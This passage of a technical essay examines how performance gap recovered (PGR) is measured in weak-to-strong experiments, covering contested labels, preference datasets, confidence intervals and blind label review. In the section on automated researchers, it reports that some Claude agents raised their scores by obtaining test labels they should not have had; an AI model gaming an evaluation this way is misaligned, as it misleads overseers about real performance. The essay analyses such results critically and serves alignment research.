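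Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using 640 items that ask whether a text is consistent with its source. After they corrected the labels, a model fine-tuned on the original labels fell from second to eighth out of nine, and GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned, rose from third to first. Another fine-tuned model slipped only from first to second. The test somewhat favored the general language models, because Nahum and colleagues reviewed only the items on which a group of such models disagreed with the label, so any mistake the group shared with the original label went uncorrected.

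Models of the same type can differ greatly in how much they depend on label quirks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) had 114 models answer about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks and flagged labels that stronger models tended to reject. On preference benchmarks, one reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel think it may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmarks. An experimenter therefore can't rely on a standard correction for PGR derived from someone else's models.

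None of these studies is a weak-to-strong experiment, and most of the labels in them were wrong rather than disputed. The studies make the second case plausible but do not show that it is more common than the third. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure w, s and c on contested items.

### PGR above 1

A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling, which seems impossible if the ceiling represents everything that the strong model knows. Contested items can produce this result if the student matches their gold labels better than the ceiling does. The exact condition is

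q(s − c) > (1 − q)(C − S)

In the running example, the student is 10 points behind the ceiling on the other items, so it would have to be more than 40 points ahead on the contested ones for its PGR to exceed 1, which is implausible. If it were only 1 point behind, a lead of just over 4 points would be enough. Contested labels can therefore push a student's PGR over 1 only if it is already close to the ceiling on the other items.

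It is also unclear why a student would predict gold labels better than a model trained on them. Different raters may have labeled the training and test items. The ceiling model would then have learned the training raters' habits, which don't help on the test items, while the student might predict the more common view.

Contested labels are a poor explanation for the best-known recent examples of performance gap recovered (PGR) above 100%, which come from math questions with a single right answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with students from the Llama 3 family. On MATH, a harder set, it reports 126.8% with DeepSeek models, and 134.2% after another round of training.

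The leads behind these percentages are small. The published accuracies and PGRs imply that the Llama ceiling scored about 80.4% on GSM8K, while the student scored 81.5%, a lead of about 15 questions out of 1,319. On MATH, the DeepSeek student's PGR of 126.8% corresponds to a lead of about 11 questions out of 500.

Whether such a lead could be luck depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If this happens on D questions, the standard error of the lead is about √D questions. The lead of 15 questions is more than two standard errors only if D is below about 56, or 4% of the test. If exactly one model were right on 10% of the questions, the lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. The lead of 11 on MATH reaches two standard errors only if D is about 30 or less.

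Reporting the best of several settings also inflates a PGR. The 120.5% was the best result from four filtering thresholds. But all four students beat the implied ceiling, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, so the choice of threshold can't fully explain a PGR above 100%.

Another explanation is that the ceiling comes from one copy of the strong model, trained once on a particular set of gold labels, so better training data could raise it. Philippov and colleagues had frontier models relabel a standard training set for their word-sense task. Three older systems, retrained on the new labels with no other change, improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled. The new labels came from stronger models, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization, but it shows that training on gold labels can leave a model below its potential. In the math experiments, the filtered, model-written solutions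 that the students learned from may simply have been better training data than the dataset's own solutions.

### When the weak supervisor matches or beats the ceiling

If the weak supervisor and the ceiling have the same accuracy, PGR requires dividing by zero. If the weak supervisor is more accurate, the formula gives a meaningless number. Guo and Yang (2024) ran into this in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* when they used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B.

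| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, filtered labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| ETHICS (commonsense) | 0.894 | 0.669 | 0.859 | 0.865 |
| GSM8K | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.126 |

Guo and Yang rightly treat PGR as invalid on the first two datasets and leave it out. On HellaSwag, the filtered student beat both of the models it was compared with, yet its PGR would have been −2. On ETHICS, the student with ordinary training did more than 19 points worse than either comparison model, yet its PGR would have been about 7.8.

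On GSM8K, the ceiling scored only one point above the supervisor, so PGR is defined but magnifies small differences in score. The student with ordinary training scored 2.4 points below its supervisor, which gave it a PGR of −2.43.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports even more extreme values for models trained on preferences between chatbot replies. A student trained with a confidence loss on one harmlessness dataset had a PGR of 1537.5%, and a student trained by another method on a helpfulness dataset had a PGR of −1315.4%. The first figure means the student improved on its supervisor by about 15 times as much as the ceiling did. If the student gained 2 points, for example, the ceiling gained only 0.13.

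Contested items can contribute to such tiny gaps. If their labels are unpredictable, they shrink the gap in proportion to their share of the test set, so a test with half its items evenly split has half the gap it would have without them. But they would have to make up more than 99% of the test to shrink a 25-point gap to 0.13 points. A gap that small must have been narrow to begin with, or some other problem must have lowered the ceiling.

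For contested items to put the weak supervisor level with the ceiling or ahead of it, the weak supervisor has to do better on them, by enough that

q(w − c) ≥ (1 − q)(C − W)

In the running example, w − c would have to be 1.0, meaning the weak supervisor would match every contested gold label and the ceiling would match none. With a true gap of 2 points, an 8-point advantage on the contested items would be enough. But the ImageNet results suggest that larger models fit label quirks more closely than smaller ones, which would tend to widen the measured gap. The results in the table also have simpler explanations. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B are about the same size, and Guo and Yang trained the weak supervisor and the ceiling on different parts of the data, so the supervisor may not have been weaker on these tasks at all.

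An extreme PGR can distort the mean across datasets. If three datasets have PGRs of 0.5, 0.6 and 15.4, the mean is 5.5 and the median is 0.6. Burns and colleagues report medians across their language tasks, which reduces the effect of extreme values. But a median doesn't show how many of the PGRs were calculated from a gap close to zero, so readers need to see the gaps as well.

### How precise a PGR is

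The student's gain and the gap come from the same items and both involve the weak supervisor's score, so an experimenter can't treat them as independent. The calculation has to pair the models' results item by item. Score each model 1 on an item if it matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. For item i, let aᵢ be the student's score minus the weak supervisor's, and let bᵢ be the ceiling's score minus the weak supervisor's. PGR is the sum of the aᵢ divided by the sum of the bᵢ. With n items, its standard error is approximately

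standard error = √[average of (aᵢ − PGR × bᵢ)²] / (√n × gap)

Suppose the running example has 1,000 items, none of them contested. The student is right on every item its supervisor gets right, and the ceiling is right on every item the student gets right. Then aᵢ and bᵢ are both 1 on 150 items, which contribute (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 each. Only the ceiling is right on another 100 items, which contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each. The remaining 750 contribute nothing. The average is (24 + 36) / 1,000 = 0.06, so the standard error is √0.06 / (√1,000 × 0.25) = 0.031, and the 95% interval for the PGR is about 0.54 to 0.66. If the three models made their mistakes independently, the standard error would be 0.053.

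Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are contested and have unpredictable labels, as in the first case. If all three models give the same answers to them, the smaller gap raises the standard error only to 0.035. If each model instead answers them independently at random, the standard error rises to 0.056 and the interval widens to 0.49–0.71. The PGR is still 0.60 on average, but restoring the original precision would take about 3,200 items. A confidence loss may reduce precision further, since it can push models with nearly the same initial leaning to opposite answers.

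The formula becomes unreliable when the gap is only two or three times its own standard error. A bootstrap can detect this. Philippov and colleagues compare two systems by repeatedly drawing a new sample of test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both accuracies on each sample. For PGR, the experimenter would do the same with all three accuracies. If the weak supervisor matches or beats the ceiling in some samples, the data can't support a PGR, and it is better to report the three accuracies.

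Another option, Fieller's method, avoids dividing by the gap. To check whether the PGR could be 0.60, the experimenter calculates aᵢ − 0.60 × bᵢ for every item and sees whether the average is within about two standard errors of zero. The PGR values that pass this check form the confidence interval. When the gap is indistinguishable from zero, the interval is unbounded in at least one direction, which correctly shows that the test has not determined the PGR.

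When an experimenter splits one multiple-choice question into several yes/no items, a model that misses one is likely to miss another, so the bootstrap should resample whole questions. The methods above ignore differences between training runs. Le and colleagues trained with three random seeds and averaged the accuracies before calculating PGR. When the gap is small, this is safer than averaging three PGRs.

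Sorting the test items removes the bias but leaves fewer items. If an experimenter sorts a random sample of 300 items and finds that 60 are contested, they can calculate the PGR on the other 240. In the running example, its standard error would be 0.06 if the models' correct answers were nested and 0.11 if their mistakes were independent. In the second case, the contested items lowered the PGR from 0.60 to 0.45. The experimenter could detect a bias that large with this sample if the models' correct answers mostly overlap, but would probably miss the rise to 0.67 in the third case.

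## Reading results on human preference data

Students trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer have recovered from a tenth to nearly all of the performance gap. Contested items are probably more common here than in the other tasks, because many of the choices depend on taste. Disagreement among raters might have contributed to the low scores, and it also makes it harder to know what a high-scoring student has learned.

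### Why raters disagree about replies

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with each rater's answer. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both replies in a pair, and in MultiPref, four raters compared the replies directly. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs.

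One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first reply took 356 words to list things to consider, and the second took 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and raters disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. These were the most common causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
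|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style and underspecified requests influence more than 75% of disagreements. However, they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the raters, and when three of them sorted the same pairs, they agreed only moderately with each other. Some diverging pairs are also hard or mislabeled rather than contested, since a rater who overlooked a mistake would probably withdraw their judgment after seeing it.

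A weak supervisor's labels are unlikely to reflect these disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on HelpSteer2. In one version, the two replies' scores differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on the better reply and by 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. A student trained on such a model's labels would get labels nearly as confident for the necklace replies as for a pair with an obvious winner.

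Models that predict the spread of raters' scores did somewhat better. The best of them gave a diverging pair a higher disagreement score than an agreed pair 65% of the time, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. That best model was about two points less accurate at predicting which reply raters preferred.

### Explanations for the low scores of 2023

Burns and colleagues used comparisons collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. With ordinary training, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close to them in size. They left open why reward models did so much worse than models for language tasks, but their experiments provide some evidence about three possible reasons.

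The first possible explanation is overfitting to the weak labels. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had seen all the training data once. But stopping training at peak accuracy, which requires gold labels, raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on language tasks. Overfitting therefore lowers PGR on preference data but doesn't explain why it is lower there than on language tasks.

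Another possibility is that the concept of a better reply is not salient, so the student does not represent it prominently enough for weak labels to elicit it. To test this, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to generate all the replies in the comparison data, without telling it which ones people preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10–20 points, and combining it with gold-label stopping brought PGR to 30–40%.

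Burns and colleagues call this competitive with their results on other tasks. The comparison is a little generous, since students on language tasks would also gain about 10 points if gold labels were used to decide when to stop training. Still, generative fine-tuning removed part of the shortfall without changing any preference labels, so that part is hard to attribute to disputed labels. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student could have learned from the text itself what good replies look like.

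A third possibility is that label disputes lower PGR, which can happen if the supervisor and the ceiling have learned raters' habits that the student has not. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% on uncontested pairs, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 95%, for a PGR of 0.50. Suppose also that 39% of all pairs are contested, the same as the share of diverging pairs in MultiPref. If the supervisor scores 60% on those pairs, the student 50% and the ceiling 70%, the overall PGR falls to 0.19. If the student instead learns its supervisor's habits and also scores 60%, the overall PGR is 0.40.

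Disputed pairs could therefore explain most of the shortfall in the first case but only about a quarter in the second. The second case seems more realistic because the student learns the supervisor's habits from the weak labels. Low salience has better experimental support as an explanation, though nobody has published separate scores for the three models on agreed and disputed pairs.

### Evidence from public preference data

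Le and colleagues ran similar experiments on public datasets. The following results are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, using ordinary training.

| Dataset | Source of gold labels | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | People, filtered for agreement | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 0.32 |
| Anthropic Helpful | People | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 0.99 |
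| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 0.73 |

HelpSteer3 had a much lower PGR than Anthropic Helpful, even though HelpSteer3's makers had removed the pairs with the widest disagreement. This suggests that disagreement is not the main cause of low PGRs.

However, the evidence is weak because the gaps are small. The student's lead over its supervisor on HelpSteer3 is about 16 of 915 test pairs. With models from the Qwen family, the PGRs on the same three datasets were −0.88, 1.73 and −0.89. The negative score on UltraFeedback can't come from disagreement among human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. These results mainly show that a low PGR isn't a fixed property of preference data.

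### How HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 filter disagreement

The automated researchers' PGR of 0.97 comes from a test that draws on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, so how Nvidia handled disagreement among raters when making these datasets affects what that score means. Nvidia measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

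Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate how helpful each reply was on a five-point scale. If the ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the reply. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where even these were more than two points apart. Agreement rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the final filter. The finished dataset excludes about half of the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that some differences came from raters' preferences rather than misunderstandings.

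Filtering has an even clearer effect in the direct comparisons that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected for the same replies. Raters chose a number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Agreement among the raw answers was 0.489. Without any rater changing an answer, it rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three closest answers and dropped the 10% of pairs where these were more than two points apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

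In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same rules to answers from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries. They report agreement of 0.890 across 40,476 pairs, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual pairs to 0.897 for code pairs. In their view, a wide spread means the pair was too subjective or raters missed something important. They published the pairs whose average rounds to zero but did not train reward models on them.

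These rules keep only pairs for which all three raters preferred the same reply. Two raters who prefer different replies are at least two points apart, and exactly two points apart only if they answered −1 and 1. The limit on spread removes pairs with wider gaps. If a pair's three answers are a mixture of −1 and 1, their average rounds to zero, so the rule against zeros removes that pair.

But the pair may still be contested, and under this rule adding raters makes the dispute more likely to be hidden, although more raters would normally help reveal it. Suppose people are evenly divided about the necklace replies, and every rater answers either −2 or 2. Three raters all take the same side 25% of the time, and otherwise the ratings are too widely spread to keep the pair. With four raters, at least three take the same side 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always do, so the pair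 always enters the dataset with three identical answers.

### The automated researchers' result

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They took the training pairs and part of the test from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They took the rest of the test from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two reward model benchmarks, to see whether students could handle unfamiliar data.

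Two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best of four existing methods: training on all weak labels, training on the confident ones, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each starting from a different, deliberately vague idea, and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Some agents also raised their scores by finding out test labels they should not have had, including labels for the items they were least certain about.

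The researchers then tried two of the best methods on other tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. Math solutions are right or wrong, so the first method's success on them suggests that it does more than predict taste.

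A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 on a helpfulness preference dataset, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct weak labels, and these were too slight to help. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model to answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. The preferences could also have been slight because the pairs were disputed, but the trial did not test this. Even a real gain of this size would be hard to detect. If the old and new models differed in correctness on 10% of pairs, a half-point gain would need about 16,000 test pairs to reach two standard errors.

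### How the agents' methods treat uncertain pairs

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Three of these methods reduce the influence of uncertain labels in different ways.

Epiplexity, which scored 0.62, softens labels that are hard for the student to learn. It first replaces the weak labels with predictions from copies of the strong model, each trained on the weak labels for a different part of the data. It then measures how much the student's loss on each pair falls during a trial run. The 60% of pairs with the largest falls keep their labels. The labels of the remaining pairs move toward 0.50, and the least learnable move furthest. For example, a label of 0.80 that moves halfway becomes 0.65.

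This would soften the label of a contested pair if the weak labels for similar pairs followed no pattern. But if the supervisor consistently favors longer replies, its label for the necklace pair is easy to learn and stays sharp, no matter how evenly people are split. It would also soften an unusual but correct label on a hard pair.

Overlap Density, which scored 0.75, selects half of the training pairs. It favors pairs whose weak labels can be predicted from the student's internal representations and match the labels of similar pairs. It also favors labels of medium uncertainty, about 0.89 or 0.11, on the theory that very confident labels reflect shortcuts and very uncertain ones are noise. On this part of the selection score, a label of 0.55 does about as badly as a label of 1. The method therefore tends to drop pairs on which the supervisor is very uncertain, along with some on which it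 is very confident.

EM Posterior, the method in the production trial, scored 0.78. It asks the strong model to compare the replies using several prompts and both orders, estimates how reliable the weak label is for that kind of pair, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the strong model gives the second reply a 0.60 chance of being better, and the supervisor also picks it. If the supervisor picks the second reply 70% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is not, the new label is

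(0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.72

If the supervisor picks it half the time in both cases, its choice carries no information and the label stays at 0.60. The label is soft where both sources of evidence are weak. But if the strong model starts at 0.95 and the supervisor's choice is uninformative, the label stays at 0.95, even if people are evenly divided. The method preserves the model's uncertainty, which may differ from how people are divided.

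The highest-scoring of the five methods, at 0.93, encourages confidence instead. It looks for a pattern in the strong model's activations that might separate better replies from worse ones, and gives little weight to pairs where this pattern disagrees with the weak label. It then adjusts the student to choose confidently and to keep the same choice when the two replies swap places. On a contested pair, this rewards the student for firmly choosing either reply.

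None of these methods is designed to distinguish a disputed pair from a hard one, and the agents had no reason to look for a method that was. PGR depended only on which reply the student preferred, so a probability of 0.55 counted the same as 0.99. The softer labels helped by reducing the effect of bad training examples, but that doesn't show that the finished student was uncertain about disputed pairs.

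### What a PGR of 0.97 can mean

Contested pairs alone could not easily produce a PGR of 0.97. Suppose a fifth of the test pairs were contested, and the supervisor and the ceiling both scored 50% on them. On the uncontested pairs, suppose the supervisor scored 70%, the ceiling scored 95%, and the student's PGR was only 0.80. The student would then have to score 67% on the contested pairs to reach 0.97 overall. It is hard to see why a student would predict contested labels so much better than the ceiling does.

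How to interpret these results depends on what the ceiling learned from the gold labels. Code makes up 22% of HelpSteer3, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics another 12%. On many of these pairs, the ceiling may have learned to recognize the correct reply, while on pairs like the necklace one it may have learned how long a reply these raters like. A student that matches the ceiling could have learned both, since the supervisor was trained on the same kind of gold labels and could pass on the raters' taste. Predicting that taste is a reasonable goal for a chatbot's reward model, but success at it is little evidence that weak supervision can bring out knowledge the supervisor lacks.

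The 0.97 is also the best of many attempts scored on the same test pairs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The score on new pairs could be lower even if every gold label were correct.

The most useful additional data would be the individual ratings from before filtering, which Zhang and colleagues released for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. With these ratings, an experimenter could calculate PGR on the pairs where raters agree and compare the student's probabilities with the raters' votes on the rest. A high PGR on the agreed pairs would show that the student had learned judgments that most people share. To help separate knowledge from taste, the experimenter could also include pairs where correctness and style favor different replies, such as a short correct reply and a long, well-formatted one with a mistake in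 it.

Another test is to have new people label the same pairs. If the ceiling's lead over the supervisor shrinks under the new labels, some of that lead probably came from the original raters' habits. Testing on another dataset is a cheaper but rougher substitute. In experiments by Le and colleagues, a Llama ceiling trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6%. A model trained on gold labels therefore learns a good deal that is specific to one dataset.

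A student trained with the confidence loss on HelpSteer3 shows how much the choice of raters might matter. It did worse than its supervisor on HelpSteer3, with a PGR of −0.40, but scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, matching the HelpSteer3 ceiling and beating its supervisor by 8 points. The student may have lost some preferences specific to the HelpSteer3 raters while keeping more widely shared ones. However, this is one result among many mixed ones, and the datasets also differ in reply length, with preferred replies averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

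## Checking whether an override was right

When a student overrides its supervisor, it may have corrected an error, taken a defensible side in a real dispute, or made an error of its own. Accuracy distinguishes only two outcomes, right and wrong, and it relies on a gold label that may itself be mistaken. On a yes/no item, there are three ways for a student to depart from the labels:

| The student departs from | Accuracy counts this as | It may instead be |
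|---|---|---|
| The weak label only | A corrected error | A match with a wrong gold label, or a defensible side |
| The gold label only | A copied error | A right answer that the gold label misses, or a defensible side |
| Both labels | A new error | A right answer that both labels miss, or a defensible side |

To find out which it was, an experimenter needs people to look at the items.

### A blind review of disagreements

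The following procedure keeps reviewers from favoring the model or the answer key.

1. Draw a random sample from each of the three groups in the table, and a control sample of items on which the student and both labels agree.
2. Shuffle the items and show each with both possible answers, without saying who gave which.
3. Have at least two better-informed raters judge each item separately and write a reason. They can choose "yes", "no", "both defensible" or "cannot tell".
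4. Show each rater the others' reasons, and the student's if it gave one, all without names. Raters may then change their verdicts.
5. Reveal where the answers came from and compare how often each verdict occurs in each group.

An experimenter who has already sorted the test items with several raters can reuse much of that work.

Who counts as better informed depends on the item. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used medical experts and fact-checkers to check labels for factual errors in medical text. The experts applied their professional judgment, and the fact-checkers compared the text with published sources. Both groups looked for errors themselves before reading comments on the errors others had reported. On the haircut question, no qualification settles the matter, and a better-informed rater is someone who knows the context and has considered the reasons on both sides.

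Reviewers need a separate "cannot tell" verdict because the student may be more capable than they are. For example, a reviewer who can't factor 3,599 should not call its factors a matter of opinion. Reviewers may be able to settle such cases when they see the student's reason in step 4.

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 70% on a 1,000-item test and the student scores 85%. The student overrides the supervisor on 210 items. It matches the gold label on 180 of these and differs from both the gold label and the supervisor's label on the other 30. Reviewers check 60 of the 180 and all of the 30, and reach a decision on every item they check.

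| Group | Reviewed | Student right | Both defensible | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from the weak label only | 60 of 180 | 42 | 15 | 3 |
| Departs from both labels | 30 of 30 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Estimate for all 210 overrides | | 132 (63%) | 57 (27%) | 21 (10%) |

According to the gold labels, 86% of the overrides were right. The review suggests that 63% corrected an error and another 27% took one side of a dispute. The second figure is rough, because a rate of 15 out of 60 could easily be 9 points too high or too low for the first group.

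The control sample shows whether 27% is unusual. If reviewers find both answers defensible on 5% of the controls, the student's overrides are concentrated on disputed items. If the figure is 25%, the overrides are no more disputed than the rest of the test, or the reviewers choose that verdict too readily.

Controls can also reveal errors that the models and the key share. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two language models to judge whether AI tutors were sycophantic. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the two judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed, and they overturned 10 of the 100. In the invented example, the student and both labels agree on 670 items. If 10% of those answers were wrong, there would be 67 errors among them, about three times as many as among the overrides.

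### What a blind review found

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar review. The paper compares GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. At least one of the two models disagreed with the label on 163 of 990 benchmark items. A member of the team judged these 163 items and 20 controls without seeing the labels or the models' answers. A language model made a second pass to flag items for one of the researchers to decide.

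Both models rejected the label on 55 items. The reviewers' verdicts on these differed greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Label right | Models right | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Does the evidence support this answer? | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench | Which reply is better? | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | Which reply is correct? | 4 | 1 | 10 |

A label can be right even when two models reject it. On HaluEval, where a reviewer can compare the answer with a short text, the rejected labels were nearly always wrong. On JudgeBench, the reviewers usually reached no decision. Many JudgeBench items involve mathematics, code or logic, so some of the undecided items may have been too hard to check rather than open to dispute.

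The review also changed which model looked better. On the 240 HaluEval items, JEV had 30 errors and GPT-6 had 32 according to the original labels. After the corrections, JEV had 10 and GPT-6 had 4.

The reviewers confirmed the label on 18 of the 20 controls. Twenty controls are too few to precisely estimate the rate of shared errors, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) shows how a review can favor the models when it isn't blind. Two adjudicators saw the original label and the reasons two language models had given for their answers. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, they took a majority vote that counted the original label, the two models and themselves. On a yes/no item, their own votes would then be split, so whenever both models rejected the label, the vote would go against it three to two.

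### Model labels compared with crowd labels

Two studies of preferences between chatbot replies found that training on a model's labels can work as well as or better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The studies used different standards for "better", and neither had people review the individual disagreements.

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a model with 125 million parameters on half of a set of 100,000 crowd-labeled pairs. The model then labeled the other half and agreed with the crowd on 60.6% of those pairs. Tao and Li trained larger models to write replies, using either the small model's labels or the crowd's, and scored the replies with a separate reward model. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with the crowd's. When GPT-4 compared replies from students trained on the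 two sets of labels, using 100 prompts, each side won about half the time.

Where the small model and the crowd disagreed, the reward model rated the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li describe this as the small model being better in nearly half of the cases, but the crowd's choice was rated higher slightly more often. Over all pairs, the reward model favored the small model's choice over the crowd's on about 17% and the crowd's choice on about 22%. The small model is therefore 39 points behind the crowd if the crowd's labels are treated as correct, but only about 4 points behind if the reward model's ratings are.

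Most of these disagreements seem to be near-ties. The average gap in reward between the two replies was 2.27 when the small model and the crowd agreed, and 0.36 in the crowd's favor when they disagreed. For 100 agreements and 100 disagreements, Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which reply was better. On average, GPT-4 gave its more frequent answer 84% of the time on the agreements and 66% on the disagreements. Choosing at random would give 62%, so GPT-4 was barely more consistent than chance on the disagreements.

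The size of the reward gap between two replies doesn't show whether people would find both defensible. When one user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the small model chose a reply that listed kale and broccoli (reward 6.82), and the crowdworker chose one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients (reward 3.25). Tao and Li say the small model's choice seems better here. But the request is arguably underspecified, and language model judges tend to penalize replies that ask what the user meant. A blind reviewer might well have called both choices defensible.

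The second study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses a method called internal coherence maximization. A pretrained model searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The labels must also obey simple rules, such as that two replies can't each be better than the other. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs from the Alpaca dataset, then tested it on 933 more pairs.

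| Source of training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internal coherence maximization | 68.0% |
| One crowdworker per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |

Here "better" means closer to the majority vote of four human labels. A single crowdworker's label can differ from that vote even if nobody makes a mistake. If people split 70–30 on a pair, about 30% of crowdworkers will give the minority answer. A method that consistently picks the majority answer will beat such labels without correcting any errors. The lead is also only about 23 pairs, which is less than two standard errors if exactly one of the two models is right on more than about 14% of the test.

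The comparison also depends on which people supply the labels. For reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 pairs, production-quality human labels gave better results on average than internal coherence maximization.

The same study has stronger evidence of real correction from a task that asked which of two blog posts a man had written. The answer key came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, so it didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the posts. People were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right about 80% of the time with its own labels. A model that departs from human labels on this task and scores higher has therefore corrected errors.

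### Why unlabeled data cannot show who was right

Reviewers are expensive, but an experimenter cannot, in general, learn which departures were right by studying how models disagree on unlabeled data, even a large amount of it. Li and Cai (2026) proved this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* with an example that has two supervisors and two possible worlds. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

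- Supervisor 1 gives an item the score 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives it −2u + z − v.
- The student can represent u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2.
- The true score is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B.

The unlabeled data are the same in both worlds, because the items, the supervisors' scores and the students' scores are all the same. Only the true scores differ. In world A, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student it trains is off by 1.5u + z − v, which gives 4.25. The other errors follow in the same way:

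| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The student of supervisor 1 departs from its supervisor in the same way in both worlds, by leaving out v. This raises its error by 1 in world A and lowers it by 3 in world B, so no amount of unlabeled data can show whether the departure was an improvement.

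The two worlds also differ in which supervisor the student should trust more. If the student trains on a weighted average of the two supervisors' scores, the best weights are 5/8 for supervisor 1 and 3/8 for supervisor 2 in world A, and the reverse in world B. In each world, the best weights give an error of 2, equal weights give 2.25, and the other world's best weights give 3. Without trusted labels, no way of choosing the weights can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both worlds.

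A few trusted labels solve the problem. If u and v are both 1, the true score is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B, so one exact label is enough to tell the two worlds apart. Li and Cai show that when the labels are noisy and many worlds are possible, the expected error above the best achievable is at most (m − 1)V/n, where m is the number of supervisors, n is the number of trusted labels, and V is an upper limit on the average squared label for any item. In this example, if the noise variance is 1, V is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, so with 100 trusted labels the expected excess error is at most 0.0325.

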